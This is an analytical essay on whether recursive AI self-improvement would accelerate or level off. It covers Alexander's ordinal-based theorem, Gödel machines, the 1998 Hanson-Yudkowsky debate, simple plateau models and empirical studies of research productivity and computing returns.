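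Short computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints.

| What the program prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The program for 0 | 1 |
| The program for 1 | 2 |
| The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, forever | ω · 2 |

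A program qualifies as a name for an ordinal only if everything it prints also qualifies. Alexander thinks that naming larger ordinals takes intelligence because it means noticing a pattern and writing a single program that captures all of it. No machine can list every qualifying program, because the program that produced the list would itself qualify and would be missing from it.

Alexander measures an agent by imagining it alone in an empty room, with unlimited time to list the programs it knows to represent ordinals. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs represent. An agent that knew only the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on would score ω.

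Now suppose that a designer knows its product's code and also knows that the product is truthful, meaning that everything the product knows is true. The proof has four steps:

1. From the product's code, the designer writes a program, P, that prints every program the product would list in the empty room.
2. Since the product is truthful, the designer knows that everything P prints qualifies, so P qualifies too.
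3. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than all those on the product's list, which is exactly the product's score.
4. The designer knows that P qualifies, so the designer's own score must be greater than P's ordinal, and therefore greater than the product's score.

If the product scores ω, for example, the designer scores at least ω + 1. The designer only has to reason about the product's code, so the proof works even if running the code would take far too much computation.

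If each machine in a chain knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, the scores must fall with every generation. These scores are ordinals, which can't keep falling forever. The first step down from ω, for instance, leads to an ordinary whole number, perhaps a million, and from there at most a million more steps are possible. The chain must therefore end, though the theorem sets no general limit on its length. Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is "at least not a foregone conclusion" once AI is sufficiently advanced.

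### What the theorem leaves open

The measure ignores speed. An agent that would need a billion years to name an ordinal gets as much credit as one that needs a second. In a later paper, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), Alexander accepts that a system that scores lower than its designer could still be faster and better at solving problems in practice. He also suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what the score measures.

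Designers also seldom know that their products are truthful. The developers of a language model have all of its code and parameters, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because they can't prove that everything the model treats as true is true, and they usually know that it makes mistakes. The theorem still applies to a designer that chooses among several designs at random, if it knows that the product will be truthful. It must then know that every design it might choose is truthful, so all of them score lower than the designer.

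A machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, which has the same score as the original. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems shows that such a machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. It therefore can't know that the copy is truthful either. A designer that must be certain that its products are truthful can build only products with lower scores than its own. If it can trust a copy of itself without that certainty, it can build one with the same score, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from building something better.

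Alexander also makes an exception for designers who work together. If two machines each write part of a third and hide their code from each other, neither knows all of its code, so the third may score higher than both. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. But if a single machine designed both parents and could work out the third machine's code and truthfulness from theirs, the third would still score lower than that common ancestor. The exception also doesn't apply to a team that shares all its code and knowledge, because the team would count as one designer.

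More realistically, a product could get around the theorem by learning from the world after it leaves its designer. It might learn as an agent does in one of Alexander's examples, by accepting a large ordinal because a trusted mathematics professor vouches for it. Alexander replies that a machine makes only finitely many observations by any given time, so we could tell the designer about all of them and then compare the two. The designer would again score higher, but only with the benefit of what its product had learned. The product could still score higher than the designer would have when it built the product.

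### How much a program can gain by rewriting itself

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys several other possible limits. One uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose a program rewrites itself repeatedly without any outside information. The original program and the number n are enough to describe the version after n rewrites, because anyone could run the original and count the rewrites. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million rewrites add at most about 20 bits to the description, and a billion add about 30. Matt Mahoney proved a limit of this kind, and Yampolskiy takes it to imply that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

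The calculation is sound, but a small gain in information can go with a very large gain in ability. AlphaZero started with the rules of Go and random play, and training made it better than any human player. If a short program generated its random choices, the trained network still contained hardly more information than the training program, because anyone could reproduce the network by running that program. Training had turned what the rules implied into skill that AlphaZero could use within seconds.

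A machine's complexity doesn't limit what it can do with outside information either. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a short program can run programs of any complexity when it receives them as data. But a program has to get facts about the world from outside. It can't find out how a hidden coin landed or whether an untested drug works by rewriting itself. A machine that needs such facts to design its successor has to observe and experiment, and it can't always speed up the experiments.

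Another argument, which appears in both Yampolskiy's survey and a 2008 mailing-list post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, mistakenly equates the ability to acquire a skill with the skill itself. According to this argument, an agent that could produce a more intelligent one must already be that intelligent, because it could solve a problem by building the better agent and asking it for the answer. By the same reasoning, anyone who could learn Chinese already speaks it, and the engineers who built AlphaZero were already superhuman Go players. With unlimited time, which designers don't have, the distinction might disappear.

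Yampolskiy also describes a program that would eventually stop improving, an optimiser that makes other programs run faster and then works on its own code. It might speed itself up by 20% the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds gain nothing. Running faster lets it apply its existing methods more quickly but doesn't give it new ones. A program that could also invent methods might improve further.

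### How a designer can tell that its successor is better

A designer that can produce a smarter successor must also recognise that it is smarter. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. But designers only need to judge the few programs they have built, and Yampolskiy accepts that this avoids the theorem. Judging even those few is hard in practice, because one program may be better at chess and another at poker, and nobody knows how to test general intelligence far above the tester's own level.

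Sometimes checking is much easier than designing. A weak chess player can find out which of two superhuman programs is stronger by having them play each other, and a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. It is harder to judge a research strategy that may take ten years to produce results, or advice that only an expert could assess.

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines*, uses proofs to decide when to change its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and its goal. The proof searcher looks for a change to the code together with a proof that making the change now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, even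 if that replaces the proof searcher itself.

Schmidhuber proved that a machine like this would not adopt the first small improvement it found and miss a better one, provided its axioms are consistent. Before changing its code, the machine has to prove that changing now is better than continuing to search, which might lead to a better change later. It need not calculate exactly how much better. For example, if it could double the speed of one of its subroutines in a negligible amount of time, it might easily prove that the change was worthwhile.

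The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove some true statements, and some proofs that exist may take too long to find. Löb's theorem, which Yampolskiy lists as a further obstacle, means that such a system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine therefore can't use its own axioms to establish that a successor with the same axioms will reason correctly. And if the axioms describe the world wrongly, a valid proof can still lead the machine to make a harmful change.

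These limits did not worry Schmidhuber, because he thought that if no proof of an improvement exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often improve things without a proof. Nobody proved that the Transformer would be better than the LSTM before it was adopted. Developers trained both designs and compared the results.

According to Zhang and colleagues, practical systems have given up Schmidhuber's guarantees and rely on tests and statistical estimates. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after his Gödel machine, depends on external benchmarks. Outside feedback seems important, because language models that repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Without reliable information about what is correct, their revisions sometimes make the answers worse.

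Small improvements take much more testing to detect than large ones. Suppose the old system succeeds on 50% of all tasks and the new one on 60%. If each attempts a separate random sample of 200 tasks, the expected difference is about twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If the new system succeeds on only 51%, the gain is a tenth as large, and each system needs about 20,000 tasks, a hundred times as many, to give equally strong evidence. Testing both systems on the same tasks can reduce the number needed.

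Tests can miss errors that don't affect the results, and Yampolskiy warns that they may build up from one generation to the next. If each new generation had a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that the tests missed, the chance of getting through 100 generations without one would be 37%. A designer can lower the risk by testing more thoroughly or by proving that the most important parts of the code are correct, but both take time away from the next design.

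## Design difficulty that grows faster than the designer's ability

When a machine builds a smarter successor, the successor must then design something smarter still. It is a better designer, but its task may be harder than the one its own designer faced. If difficulty grows faster than ability, the gains shrink or take longer to achieve. Critics of Good's argument have raised this objection since at least the 1990s. Some versions of it imply that intelligence would plateau, and others only that its growth would slow.

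### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 Hanson invited comments on the singularity, Vinge's name for the upheaval that superhuman intelligence would bring. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes the public debate that followed. Hanson's own comment attacked the assumption, behind many accounts of self-improvement, that an engineer would always find it equally hard to make itself 1% smarter. People who assume this also treat intelligence as a multiplier of productivity, so that a smarter engineer does the same work in less time.

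Hanson pointed out that under these assumptions, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose the first 1% gain takes a week. The second takes 1/1.01 of a week, the third takes slightly less, and infinitely many gains take a total of 101 weeks. The result changes if each gain takes more work than the one before. In the table, 100 gains make the engineer 2.7 times as intelligent.

| Extra work for each new 1% gain | Time for the first 100 gains | In the long run |
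|---|---|---|
| None | 64 weeks | Infinite within 101 weeks |
| 0.5% more than the last | 79 weeks | Infinite within 202 weeks |
| 1% more than the last | 100 weeks | Rises 1% a week forever |
| 10% more than the last | About 1,100 years | Keeps rising, ever more slowly |

The first few gains take about a week each in every row, so early progress would again reveal little about the long run.

Hanson expected the work to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, so extra years of school eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose for a century without accelerating. Computers made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. In Hanson's view, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks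 got harder."

That December, a list member named Billy Brown similarly argued in *Challenge of Design Complexity* (1998) that the more advanced a technology becomes, the more work it takes to improve it. Each new computer processor had needed more human effort to design than the last. A material built from microscopic machines might require a decision about every atom, or about 10²² decisions per pound, far too many for human designers.

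Brown also doubted that an AI could become superintelligent by improving its software alone. He thought it would need much better hardware, and that designing that hardware might require something close to superintelligence. He therefore expected sharp jumps separated by plateaus while the rest of technology caught up. He still expected overall progress to accelerate, and thought it might look like a singularity to outsiders, though the people doing the work would see it as steady progress.

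Hanson (1998) replied by quoting his earlier comment, and Yudkowsky (1998) answered that none of Hanson's examples involved feedback into intelligence. Rising IQ scores reflected better brains, but evolution, the process that had designed those brains, had not improved. Moore's law improved computers and chip-design software, but not the engineers' brains. Yudkowsky argued that a designer whose ability stays roughly constant runs out of easy improvements, while one that becomes more intelligent can see improvements it could not have thought of before.

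Hanson called this a theory of a "magic something else". IQ, knowledge, communication and design tools had all improved, but Yudkowsky counted none of them as feedback, because he reserved the word "intelligence" for something that had supposedly not improved in eons. Hanson accepted that such a thing might exist but saw no particular reason to believe it did.

Both had a point. Hanson was right that Moore's law involved some feedback, since better computers help engineers design better computers. But the engineers' brains, which were essential to the process, stayed much the same, so we can't tell from the record what would happen if every part improved. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't establish that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. A designer that finds new possible improvements after each gain still slows down if those improvements are hard enough to make.

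Hanson later argued, in a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research. If so, a brilliant designer would have little to discover. The estimated gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer is evidence against Hanson's claim. It is several hundredfold at large scale, although this figure is extrapolated from small experiments.

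Yudkowsky ended his side of the exchange with an analogy to Neanderthals, who could have dismissed talk of higher intelligence in the same way by pointing to their larger skulls and sharper stones, and "still the Cro-Magnons came." He estimated that the previous period of intelligence lasted three million years and that the current one has lasted 50,000, and he predicted that the next would last a few weeks at most. But if the next period were shorter by the same factor of 60, it would last more than 800 years. The analogy gives some reason to expect minds above the human level, but none to expect them to improve within weeks.

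In a second post, Brown wrote that an AI's first 1% improvement wouldn't show how hard the next would be. The next might be 10% harder, 0.5% harder or no harder. Hanson replied that this had been his own point. Brown also argued that an AI that keeps improving one narrow ability will eventually plateau because its other abilities can't handle the more complicated design. For example, an AI that writes code ever faster gains little if it can't test the code any faster.

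Brown also offered a rough formula for the speed of technological progress:

Progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

R is the resources available to each researcher, P is the number of researchers, I is their average intelligence, T is the current level of technology, and C is the effort researchers spend on communication. The formula accounts for rising difficulty through T, because doubling T halves progress if nothing else changes. Brown thought progress had still accelerated because resources and population had grown and communication had become easier. Raising I would speed it up further. By this formula, progress can accelerate despite rising difficulty if the other quantities improve fast enough.

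### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves called the objection the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Their main example was the brain, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors.

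In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling suggested that research on cancer and on the economy had met the same problem. One reader replied that discoveries sometimes reverse the trend, as when Newton simplified a world that had seemed hopelessly complex. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both can be true, because a theory may make old problems easy and raise harder ones.

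Allen and Greaves were writing about whether people would create human-level AI by 2045, not about what such an AI could do afterwards. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides their case into three routes, all of which they expected to be too slow: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, and building an equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts objects that without comparable measures of progress, nobody can tell whether slow progress is too slow to reach a given goal by a given date.

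Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that engineers can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Today's developers avoid the problem in another way, by training capable networks whose inner workings nobody fully understands. So the complexity of the brain has not slowed AI much.

Walsh distinguishes the difficulty of improving an AI's algorithms from the difficulty of the problems it must solve to become more intelligent. Even if the algorithms improved exponentially, those problems might get harder even faster, which could still slow the growth of its intelligence.

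### Chemistry, companies and chess

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, from early 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam bases the objection on how work grows with the size of a problem. Naam points out that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but the subject is still hard. Exact calculations are impractical for systems with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods scale as N², so doubling the number of particles quadruples the work.

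Naam suggests that designing intelligence may be similar. If it is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and later ones would be smaller still, so no successor would be more than twice as intelligent as the first AI. A reader, Paul Baumbart, graphed how intelligence would grow at different levels of design difficulty, and Naam concluded that a takeoff happens only if difficulty rises almost in proportion to intelligence.

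Good's machine surpasses any individual person, but thousands of people contribute to the design of an AI and the chips it runs on. Naam therefore expects the first smarter-than-human AI to fall far short of the organisation that created it. Being better than one brilliant engineer would not be enough for it to design a better successor by itself.

Naam also sees companies as superhuman intelligences that already try to improve themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Progress followed Moore's law, with a roughly constant doubling time, and never suddenly accelerated. This is a better answer to Yudkowsky than Hanson's examples of students and factory workers, because the product helps to make its successor. But people still supplied much of the design ability, so the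 self-improvement loop was incomplete.

The computer scientist Ed Felten drew a similar lesson from chess in a 2018 series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Over more than 30 years, computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line. Perhaps making a machine much more intelligent likewise makes it only slightly better at designing machines. Felten considers the case where intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A machine with an intelligence score of a million would then improve only twice as fast as one with a score of a thousand. Intelligence would grow without limit, but barely faster than linearly.

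Some readers objected that the straight line depends on the choice of scale. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) accepts this but argues that the usual Elo scale is the natural one because chess officials chose it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. The United States Chess Federation also divides players into classes that each span 200 points on that scale.

However, a convention for ranking chess players isn't enough to determine how self-improvement would go. The chess record shows how much skill programmers gained from more computing power and better algorithms. To predict self-improvement, we would also need to know how much more computing power, or how much better an algorithm, a more skilled designer produces. Chess ratings can't provide that information because chess programs don't design computers. Felten acknowledges that nobody knows whether machine design is like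 chess. He is right to conclude, more modestly, that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Felten also estimates how far the best programs are from perfect chess. A player that makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, in 50-move games, makes one about every two games. Felten reasons that such a player would draw about half of its games against a perfect opponent and score at least 25%, which puts it at most about 200 points below the highest possible rating. One estimate put that maximum near 3600, when AlphaZero may have been at about 3500. Felten therefore expected chess ratings to level off within a few years, though machine design may have no such ceiling.

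### A model of the plateau

A small model shows when rising difficulty leads to a plateau. Suppose that a designer of intelligence I can design a successor of intelligence J only if

J^k ≤ cI

The exponent k measures how steeply difficulty rises with the intelligence of the machine being designed. The constant c covers everything else that helps the designer, such as tools, hardware and time. Intelligence here means the ability to design AI, as it does in Baumbart's graphs. The people who build the first machine score 1, and each machine then builds the best successor it can.

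With k = 1 and c = 2, a designer can build anything up to twice as intelligent as itself, so intelligence doubles every generation. With k = 2 and c = 4, the people can build a machine that scores 2, because 2² = 4 × 1. That machine can build one that scores 2.83, the square root of 4 × 2. The next two score 3.36 and 3.67. Every machine is smarter than the one before, but none reaches 4. A machine that scored exactly 4 could design at most its equal, because 4² = 4 × 4.

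The table compares different kinds of difficulty. In each row, c is set so that people can build a first machine of intelligence 2.

| How difficulty grows | First five machines | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to J (k = 1) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | None |
| As J^1.1 | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11, 18 | 2,048 |
| As J^1.5 | 2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3, 6.1 | 8 |
| As J² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 | 4 |
| As J³ | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79, 2.82 | 2.83 |
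| Exponentially, as e^J | 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10, 3.13 | 3.15 |

For any k above 1, capability levels off at c^(1/(k−1)), a height that depends very strongly on k. Naam is right that, in this model, almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence prevents unlimited growth. But if k is 1.1, machines end up about 2,000 times as capable as the team that built the first one, which most people would call an explosion. If k is 2, they end up only four times as capable.

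The N² rule in chemistry doesn't help to choose between these rows. It describes how the amount of computation needed depends on the number of particles, and no one has shown that intelligence plays the same part in AI design as particles do in chemistry.

Unlike acceleration, a plateau doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, because the best machine a designer at the plateau can build is exactly as intelligent as the designer.

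Applying the model also exposes a mistake in the original version of Naam's argument, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam wrote that if design is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could build one only 70% as intelligent as itself. With I = 2 and k = 2, that successor scores 1.41, the square root of 2, so c must be 1. But then the makers, who score 1, can build nothing above 1, so they could not have built the AI. They need c to be at least 4 to build it, and the AI can then build a successor that scores at least 2.83, or 41% more than itself.

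Naam's updated version gives the corrected figures of 40% and 19%, which match the table. Gwern Branwen found another problem with the 70% figure. An AI can easily copy itself, so rising difficulty can stop progress but can't make each generation less intelligent than the last.

Brown's jumps and lulls fit the same model if c rises in steps. Suppose k is 2 and a line of machines has almost reached its plateau at 4 when new hardware doubles c to 8. The plateau rises to 8, and the next three machines score about 5.7, 6.7 and 7.3 as progress slows again. The long-term pace then depends on how often better hardware arrives, and even a very intelligent machine has to wait for it if it can't speed up its arrival.

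### Too hard, or only more work

A task can be difficult in two ways. It may require a minimum level of ability, so that a designer below that level fails however long it tries, or it may just take a lot of work, so that a less able designer takes longer. The essay *Why AI may not foom* uses the second idea, describing each possible improvement by how much it multiplies performance and how much intellectual labour it requires.

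Suppose that building a machine of intelligence J takes J^k units of work, and that a designer works at a rate proportional to its own intelligence. Each machine builds one twice as intelligent as itself, and the first doubling takes a year. The table shows how many years it takes to reach each level of intelligence.

| Intelligence reached | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
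| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 21 | 106 |
| 16 | 4 | 15 | 85 | 150,000 |

Intelligence has no ceiling in any column. With k = 2, which previously gave a plateau at 4, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so intelligence rises by a steady one point a year. If designers can take as long as they need, Naam's N² difficulty therefore slows growth but doesn't stop it. With exponential difficulty, the fourth doubling takes 150,000 years, so anyone watching would probably take the slowdown for a plateau.

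The plateau returns if every generation has the same deadline. A designer that must finish in a fixed time can do at most an amount of work proportional to its intelligence. The most it can build is the largest J for which J^k ≤ cI, where c is the time allowed. This is the condition in the first model. A fixed budget of time or computing power can therefore cause a plateau even if no design strictly requires a minimum level of ability. The deadline has to apply to each design separately, because if later machines can continue their predecessors' unfinished work, the total work keeps growing and the plateau disappears.

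It is harder to say whether strict thresholds exist. Vinge's fast-thinking dog is meant as an example of one. But in a reply to Brown, Leitl (1998) pointed out that living organisms are far more complex and robust than anything engineers have made, even though nobody designed them.

Evolution is therefore evidence against an absolute threshold, at least up to the human level, but blind search is too slow for it to be evidence against practical ones. Leitl expected computation to become cheap enough for engineers to use evolution's method. The method would help most with designs that a computer can test quickly, and much less with those that need months of training before anyone knows whether they work.

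### Branwen's replies

*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a broader argument from computational complexity theory, which studies how the computing power needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The argument is that most problems that matter to an intelligent agent get harder so quickly as they grow that even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. It would therefore gain only slightly greater rewards, so powerful AI would change little. Gwern disputes nearly every step, but only some of his replies also count against the claim that self-improvement will level off.

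His first reply is that the theory usually describes how hard it is to find exact answers in the worst case, which agents seldom need. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list. The known exact methods become impractically slow in the worst case as the list grows. Yet researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Go is also extremely hard in theory, but programs play it far better than people.

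The same applies to designing a successor, which has to be better than its designer but needn't be the best machine possible. This undermines the argument that k must be large because many problems are hard in theory. But k could still be large, because finding a good enough improvement could also get harder with every generation.

Branwen also objects that Naam's argument assumes fixed resources. The gains shrink if each generation gets the same amount of computation, but an AI could use more. Better code and specialised chips can make a program run many times faster, and large companies control millions of processors. In the model, faster programs and more processors increase c. A thousandfold increase in c raises the plateau a thousandfold if k is 2, but only about 32-fold if k is 3.

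The plateau can disappear if smarter machines obtain more resources. Suppose k is 2, and a machine twice as intelligent also has twice the resources, so that c is 4I instead of 4. The condition becomes J² ≤ 4I², so each machine can build one twice as intelligent as itself. Naam wrote that Baumbart's graphs included the benefit of hardware that an AI designs for itself. But the condition has no separate term for hardware, so any such benefit must be part of the assumed difficulty, and the result depends on whether the assumed difficulty is right.

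The reply about resources best answers a plateau caused by a fixed budget, but it depends on how quickly an AI can expand that budget. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky accepted that a self-improving AI's computing power would be constant or limited in the short term, "even if that maximum is the entire Internet." He thought its progress could therefore stall, quite possibly at the human level, until it could advance technology itself. Extra resources also do little to overcome a strict threshold of ability, unless the AI can use them to search for ideas it could not have reasoned its way to.

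Copying is another way to get more work done. A world-champion Go player emerges from millions of children and more than 15 years of training, but anyone with the hardware can copy AlphaZero. Branwen argues that millions of human-level machines would transform the world even if none was smarter than a person. Copying also addresses Naam's point about the size of the team, because ten thousand machines could replace ten thousand engineers. If the copies could divide the work, they would shorten the times in the table of years. But if no member of the team can make the next discovery, extra copies help only if they are more capable together than alone.

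Branwen next accepts that there may be a plateau. He argues that Good and Vinge never required intelligence to rise forever, and that wherever improvement ends, it will end above the human level. He notes that a human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and that although each added neuron seems to have brought less benefit than the one before, people still took over the planet. This is fair to Good, whose argument depends on machines leaving people "far behind" but not on infinite intelligence. But the strength of the reply depends on how high the plateau is. If difficulty grows as the cube of intelligence, the best machine that can ever exist is only 41% better at design than the first.

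Branwen argues that even a small lead in ability can be decisive in competition. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. That gap implies that Komodo would score about 94% against him in single games. If it won 94% of games, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can also build up over many decisions in business or war.

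Like Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person, this reply concerns the effects of intelligence and doesn't show that intelligence would keep rising. William Hertling, a novelist who thinks a singularity is nearer than Naam does, is cautious about the dispute. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), he compares the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely. In the model of self-improvement, the unknown quantities are k and c, and lowering k from 2 to 1.1 raises the plateau from 4 to 2,048.

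## Whether improvement has become harder in practice

In the models of a plateau, the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast design gets harder. Nobody has measured this for intelligent machines, so both sides argue from other kinds of research, where people have recorded both effort and progress.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law is the best-documented case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, worked out how much research it took to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They start from a simple equation:

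Growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of chip researchers by dividing the research spending of the main chip companies by the wage of a skilled worker. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, while the estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold. By this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

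The increase in difficulty is more gradual than it looks from that figure. The number of transistors per chip rose about a million-fold over the period, or 20 doublings. If the increase in research was spread evenly across them, each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before.

The same group found that research productivity also fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25 for heart disease and several cancers. For the US economy as a whole, it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s.

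Whether research productivity fell, and by how much, depends on what counts as an idea. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows this with the transistor data. Productivity fell 18-fold if an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The rise is so large because chips were gaining transistors 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers. Bloom's group used the percentage definition, which it called convenient, and said a more accurate title for its paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

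They did not use that definition for medicine, where they counted years of life saved because life expectancy rises in a roughly straight line. Crop yields also rise in a straight line, but there they kept the percentage. The figure for the whole economy has a different weakness. It relies on total factor productivity, which compares an economy's output with its inputs of labour and capital, and this is a poor guide to how many ideas people are having. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold.

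The transistor figure is the most reliable of the set, but it is still uncertain. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors cuts the 18-fold rise in researchers to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues suggest that the average chip researcher may also have become less able as the most talented people moved into software. They show that a few such assumptions could remove the rise, though they don't believe it was really zero. The 18-fold figure may also be too low, because chip designers in 2014 had far better tools than their predecessors in 1971, including design software that ran on chips those predecessors had made, and the industry still needed many more designers. The data therefore already include some feedback from better chips to chip design, and it did not keep productivity from falling.

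### Ten times the computing power for each step

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, examined how the computing power a program uses relates to how well it performs. They collected records from five fields and fitted a line to each field's data.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained by computing power |
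|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear gains. The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019. For protein folding, the researchers found usable figures on computing power in only five of about 200 papers. Of four oil companies, only BP had enough reliable data. BP is also the clearest example of rising difficulty, because with computing power held fixed, its success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as companies used up the easier sites.

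The last column probably overstates the contribution of computing power. Algorithms improved over the same years, and Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to make use of more computing power. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but a study they cite found that a modern chess program could have played at his level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

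The straight lines also depend on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so 242 extra points multiply the odds of winning by four. Measured by those odds, exponential growth in computing power brings exponential gains. The same paper also fits power laws to the data, in which ten times the computing power multiplies the rating by a fixed factor, about 1.12 for chess and Go, instead of adding a fixed number of points. This curve explains 80% of the variation in chess and 63% in Go. Those percentages are not strictly comparable with the ones in the table, because they refer to the logarithm of the rating, but they give little reason to prefer the straight line. If the rating itself is the measure of skill, returns diminish steeply on either curve.

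Degrees of temperature are a less arbitrary scale than chess ratings. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero, which is impossible because the atmosphere is chaotic. The slow gains may therefore reflect limits on how well weather can be predicted more than limits on intelligence.

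As with Felten's chess ratings, none of these programs designs its successor, so the study covers only one part of a self-improvement loop.

### Thorstad's five arguments

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses both studies to argue against the claim that self-improving machines will become smarter at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes the predicted growth.

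One argument is that very fast growth seldom lasts, so a forecast that it will last needs unusually good evidence. A well-known model from 1960 closely fitted past population growth and projected an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason to distrust curves that go to infinity, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines will keep improving at about their recent pace for some years.

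Thorstad's second argument is that good ideas become harder to find, just as fish become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem, because the fishing-out effect is "a feature of problems, not agents". Machines would have one advantage, since they can absorb a large body of existing knowledge more easily than people can.

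The third argument is that bottlenecks limit the speed of improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. An AI laboratory that automated all its thinking would still have to wait for experiments, power stations and chip factories. A designer may, however, find a way to do without the slow step.

Physical limits provide the fourth. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, heat restricts how densely engineers can pack them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits must eventually stop hardware from improving, but not necessarily near the human level. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so there is a lot of room above that level.

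Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites the results from chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil, and asks defenders of the hypothesis for a measure of ability that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now such a measure. But much the same progress looks nearly linear on other indices, so whether ability has grown exponentially depends on the choice of scale, as it did with the original evidence.

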